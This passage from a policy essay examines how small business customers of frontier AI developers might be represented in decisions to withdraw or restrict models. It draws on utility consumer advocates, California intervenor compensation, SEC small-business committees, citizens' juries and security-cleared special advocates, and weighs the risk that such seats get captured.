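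Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that self-regulation works at FINRA only because the SEC oversees it, and that SAFA has no equivalent overseer. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, usually after inviting public comments. An investor with no seat can therefore object to a FINRA rule, whereas a law practice could object to a SAFA standard only if the founders let it.

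The founders could still give customers seats on the board. As of September they had not settled the membership rules, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, and some people in the industry already feared that the body would shut out open-source developers. The people under discussion to lead it were former officials, an investor and safety researchers. Having customers on the board might also help the founders. Subscribers are suing on the theory that rival developers agreed to slow down at subscribers' expense, and that accusation would be harder to make if customers had seen the discussions.

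In late September, AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord, and President Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of officials to deal with the companies. The force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Trump said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). A small software company might fit into one of those categories, but this outreach does not oblige anyone to reply.

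In December, the task force and six companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to hire an outside safety auditor by December 31 and aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January. The committees are to review whether the companies keep their safety commitments. They could also ask how a withdrawal would affect customers, but the commitments don't cover this.

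### Advocates for small electricity customers

Most American states have a consumer advocate, an office that represents consumers when a utility asks to raise its prices. The office does work that no single household would pay for. Typically, the utility files its request with the state commission, and the advocate joins the case as a party. The advocate's lawyers demand the utility's internal figures, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. Its economists write their own estimate of how much revenue the utility needs, and its lawyers question the utility's witnesses. The commission must then decide based on the evidence in the record and explain its decision, which the advocate can appeal.

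Pennsylvania has two such offices, a Consumer Advocate for the public and a Small Business Advocate for firms with fewer than 250 employees on small commercial or industrial tariffs. The second exists because the two groups have opposing interests in part of every case. Once the commission has decided how much money the utility may collect, any cut to household bills means other customers pay more. The law practice and the contract-review company might likewise need separate advocates, for instance if the company wanted a long transition period and the practice wanted a faulty tool withdrawn quickly.

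There is decent evidence that consumer advocates lower prices. *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2014) compared rate reviews across states and found that regulators allowed utilities lower returns where an advocate existed. If shareholders have $5 billion invested in a utility, cutting the return by even a tenth of a percentage point saves its customers $5 million a year. But states that create an advocate may already have regulators who are tough on utilities, and the comparison can't fully rule that out.

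*Stipulations, the Consumer Advocate and Utility Regulation in Florida* (2009), by the former British electricity regulator Stephen Littlechild, found that most of the value of Florida's electricity rate cuts came from settlements the state's consumer advocate had negotiated with utilities. In return, the utilities got more freedom over accounting and profits. This shows the advocate had bargaining power, though nobody knows what the state's utility commission would have ordered without a deal.

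Unlike these offices, an advocate for AI customers would have no case to join. No commission sets the price of API access, and the June 2026 directive came without a hearing. The office would be useful only if a law also created a proceeding. Anthropic's draft bill comes closest to creating one, because a court would have to consider the harm to users before blocking a model and would need someone to explain that harm. The FRONTIER Act gives the developer a hearing, and Congress could let an advocate take part in it.

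An office with 20 lawyers and engineers might cost $5 million a year, about 0.014% of Anthropic's recent annual revenue, so money would not be the obstacle. A levy on frontier developers could pay for the office, as long as Congress set the rate and the developers could not lower it after losing a case.

### Paying outsiders to take part

Private groups can also be paid to argue before California's utilities commission if they meet two tests. The first is financial hardship, which the statute defines for an organisation as each member's economic interest being small compared with the cost of taking part effectively. This is the problem Olson described. The second is a "substantial contribution", which means the commission must have adopted at least some of the group's facts, legal arguments or recommendations. The utility pays the group's lawyers and experts at market rates and recovers the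 money from its customers.

The hardship test would fit software companies that want notice before a withdrawal. In the earlier example, no single company had reason to pay for the $1 million campaign, but a group acting for all of them could pay for it if it expected to get the money back.

Every award is a finding by the commission that an outsider affected its decision. That is better evidence than a survey of satisfied participants, but the commission is judging its own openness, and adopting one argument out of twenty can be enough for an award. California's state auditor concluded in 2013 that the commission generally followed the law in making awards but was often late. Californians also pay some of the highest electricity prices in the country. This shows that paid participation can't hold prices down by itself, but it doesn't prove that paid participation fails, because wildfires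 and many other factors contribute to the prices.

Payment after the decision is a serious drawback for a ten-person company, which would have to pay lawyers for a year or more and might get nothing. Specialised groups such as The Utility Reform Network do most of this work because they know the procedure and can wait for the money. If nobody founded a similar group for AI customers, the fund would sit unused or go to organisations with other interests.

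Congress set up a similar programme at the Federal Trade Commission in the 1970s, which paid outsiders to take part in the agency's rulemakings. Critics complained that the agency mostly funded groups that supported its own proposals, and Congress eventually abolished the programme. California's rule is less open to that abuse because applicants must meet statutory criteria, but the state agency still decides who contributed.

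### Advisers the SEC has to answer

A 2016 law gave the SEC a permanent office and a committee for small companies. The commissioners appoint the Advocate for Small Business Capital Formation, who reports to Congress every year and helps small companies that have problems with SEC rules. The commissioners also choose the Small Business Capital Formation Advisory Committee's 10 to 20 voting members, who include founders, investors and lawyers.

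The committee is useful because the SEC has to respond to it. Each time the committee makes a recommendation, the SEC must promptly publish an assessment of it and state what it intends to do, if anything. The SEC doesn't have to agree, but it can't ignore the recommendation, as an agency can with most advice.

The results have been mixed. In December 2019 the committee recommended changing the definition of an "accredited investor", a person the law considers able to risk money in unlisted companies. It wanted people to qualify through either financial knowledge or income or wealth, and it wanted the money thresholds to rise with future inflation. In 2020 the SEC let people with certain professional licences qualify but did not tie the thresholds to inflation. The SEC had been working on the definition before the committee met, so the committee deserves only part of the credit.

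Small-business advisers had also spent years asking for clearer rules on "finders", people who introduce companies to investors for a fee without registering as brokers. The SEC proposed an exemption in October 2020 but had not adopted it by mid-2025. An agency with a duty to reply can still respond favorably and then take no action.

A similar committee could advise the Commerce Department on how much notice customers need, which customers have no substitute for a model, and what a notice should contain. It would be much less useful when officials want a model offline within 90 minutes, because advisory committees meet a few times a year and federal law generally requires them to announce their meetings in advance. Small-firm review panels would also be too slow. The committee would have to do its work beforehand, perhaps by agreeing with the department on a standard transition plan that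 officials could depart from only with written reasons.

### Drawing names from a hat

Citizens' assemblies use a lottery to try to avoid the question of who gets appointed. Organisers invite a large random sample, then choose from those who accept so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. The members hear experts, discuss the subject for several days and write recommendations.

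Two British citizens' juries had an unusually clear effect on AI policy. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, and health researchers convened 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry for five days each, selecting them to reflect the population rather than by pure lottery. The jurors considered whether an AI system should be able to explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. They cared more about accuracy when the system diagnosed strokes or matched kidneys to patients, and more about explanations when it screened job applicants or chose offenders for a rehabilitation scheme. The regulator drew on this in guidance it published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020, which tells organisations to fit the explanation to the context. The guidance isn't binding, and the regulator also consulted industry, but it put the question to the jurors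 before it had settled on an answer.

During its presidency of the EU Council in 2024, the Belgian government convened 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss how the EU should handle AI. They finished in April, too late to change the EU's main AI law, the AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved in March.

A lottery should represent small users fairly well. If 60% of adults use AI at least sometimes, an assembly of 100 will have about 60 users, including some of the majority who think AI is moving too fast. But it will almost certainly have nobody from a company like the contract-review firm. If there are 20,000 such companies with two founders each, that is 40,000 people among roughly 270 million American adults, and an assembly of 100 has a 1.5% chance of including at least one of them. It would need about 4,700 members to have a 50% chance.

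A second lottery would be better than letting organisers choose which founders to invite as witnesses. An outside auditor could draw 30 names from a developer's list of business customers. Most would come from small accounts, because most accounts are small. The auditor should have the whole list, so that the developer couldn't leave out the customers who complain most.

### Evidence that officials cannot publish

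Officials may be unable to tell customers why a model is dangerous. Publishing a working jailbreak would spread it, and disclosing intelligence about a foreign group could reveal how the government got it. A representative who can't see the evidence can argue for more time only in general terms, and officials can always reply that they know something the representative doesn't.

Governments have dealt with this before by clearing particular people to see secrets. In some British immigration and national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a "special advocate" sees the evidence that the government withholds from the affected person and challenges it in a closed hearing. The American court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance can appoint cleared outsiders to argue about new legal questions. American trade negotiators show confidential texts to cleared industry advisers,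 and one committee of these advisers has represented small and minority-owned businesses.

On June 12, while officials were trying to persuade Anthropic to act, a cleared representative could have read Amazon's report and asked whether other models on sale could do the same thing. Anthropic later found that others could. This was a strong argument for a narrower order or a few days' notice, but no customer was in a position to make it.

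British special advocates complain that once they have seen the secret evidence, they can't discuss the case freely with the person they represent, so they may never learn of an innocent explanation that only that person knows. This restriction would matter less for a model withdrawal, because customers' evidence is mostly about how long it takes to switch and what breaks in the meantime, and their representative can collect it months ahead.

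Requiring a security clearance gives the government a great deal of power over who gets the job, because it can refuse to clear a critic and American courts rarely question such refusals. Clearance also takes months, so the representative has to be in place before an emergency. Access to developers' secrets would create a conflict of interest for a representative who ran a software company. That person would learn which model was about to be withdrawn before any competitor did, and might see the abilities of unreleased models. A full-time lawyer with no business in the industry would avoid that conflict but would know less about customers' problems.

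### Who would end up in the seat?

A seat reserved for customers would probably go to a large company. Airbnb and Adobe, for example, have staff who can attend meetings, and officials already know whom to call there. But large customers may want things that hurt small ones. A company that gets early access in a staged release has no reason to object to its smaller competitors having to wait.

FINRA prevents the crudest version of this by requiring a small-firm governor to work at a small firm, but small firms can have different interests. Gettenberg's main business provides financial reporting and licensed specialists to other brokers, so rules that burden small brokers could bring it more work. This does not show how Gettenberg will vote, and small firms may well have wanted someone who knows the paperwork. Similarly, a small AI consultancy that makes its money by moving clients between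 models could win a customers' seat, and it would have less to fear from model withdrawals than the customers who voted for it.

Developers have a more direct hold over customers, because they can offer a seat-holder's company free credits, early access or a better discount, and can take these away. Even without a threat, a representative would remember what happened to Windsurf. The trade advisers suffered from a broader form of capture, since about 85% of them came from companies and trade groups, according to a 2014 Washington Post count.

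A law could reduce these risks by requiring candidates to publish every discount and credit they receive, barring anyone whose company had invested in a developer or taken its money, and forbidding developers to change a seat-holder's terms during the appointment without an outside review. Elections would help only if enough customers voted. If only 3% of thousands of scattered firms voted, a developer could decide the result by emailing the firms in its startup programme. The lottery is harder to capture because nobody can campaign, but it may choose someone with no time or interest, and someone who serves for only a year would not have time to learn how the regulator works.

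### Don't they already have representatives?

Every founder, lawyer and subscriber who is a citizen can already vote for members of Congress. A reserved seat gives some of them a second form of representation that other people lack. A nurse who has never used ChatGPT could die in an attack that a frontier model made possible, but the lottery is the only design above that gives the nurse a place. The political scientist Theodore Lowi argued more generally in *The End of Liberalism* (1969) that governments which let organised interests share in public decisions end up serving those interests instead of making law for everyone.

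Public opinion gives the objection some support. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI even if the standards slowed development. Owners of firms that sell AI products have an unusually strong interest in the next release, so a board with several of them might be further from the public's view than a board with none.

But the objection is mostly about votes, and it is much weaker against an advocate who can present evidence and demand reasons, because the people who decide can still weigh safety more heavily. The nurse could have an advocate too. Developers already get a hearing in practice, so leaving their customers out doesn't make the process neutral.

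The claim that legislators already represent downstream businesses and small users also depends on whether Congress votes on the restrictions. Congress could weigh customers' interests against safety if it voted on each one, but it did not vote on the June directive, the OpenAI request or the White House accord, and the developers plan to write SAFA's standards themselves. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick about Fable did speak up for businesses that relied on it, but those businesses had lost access six days earlier.
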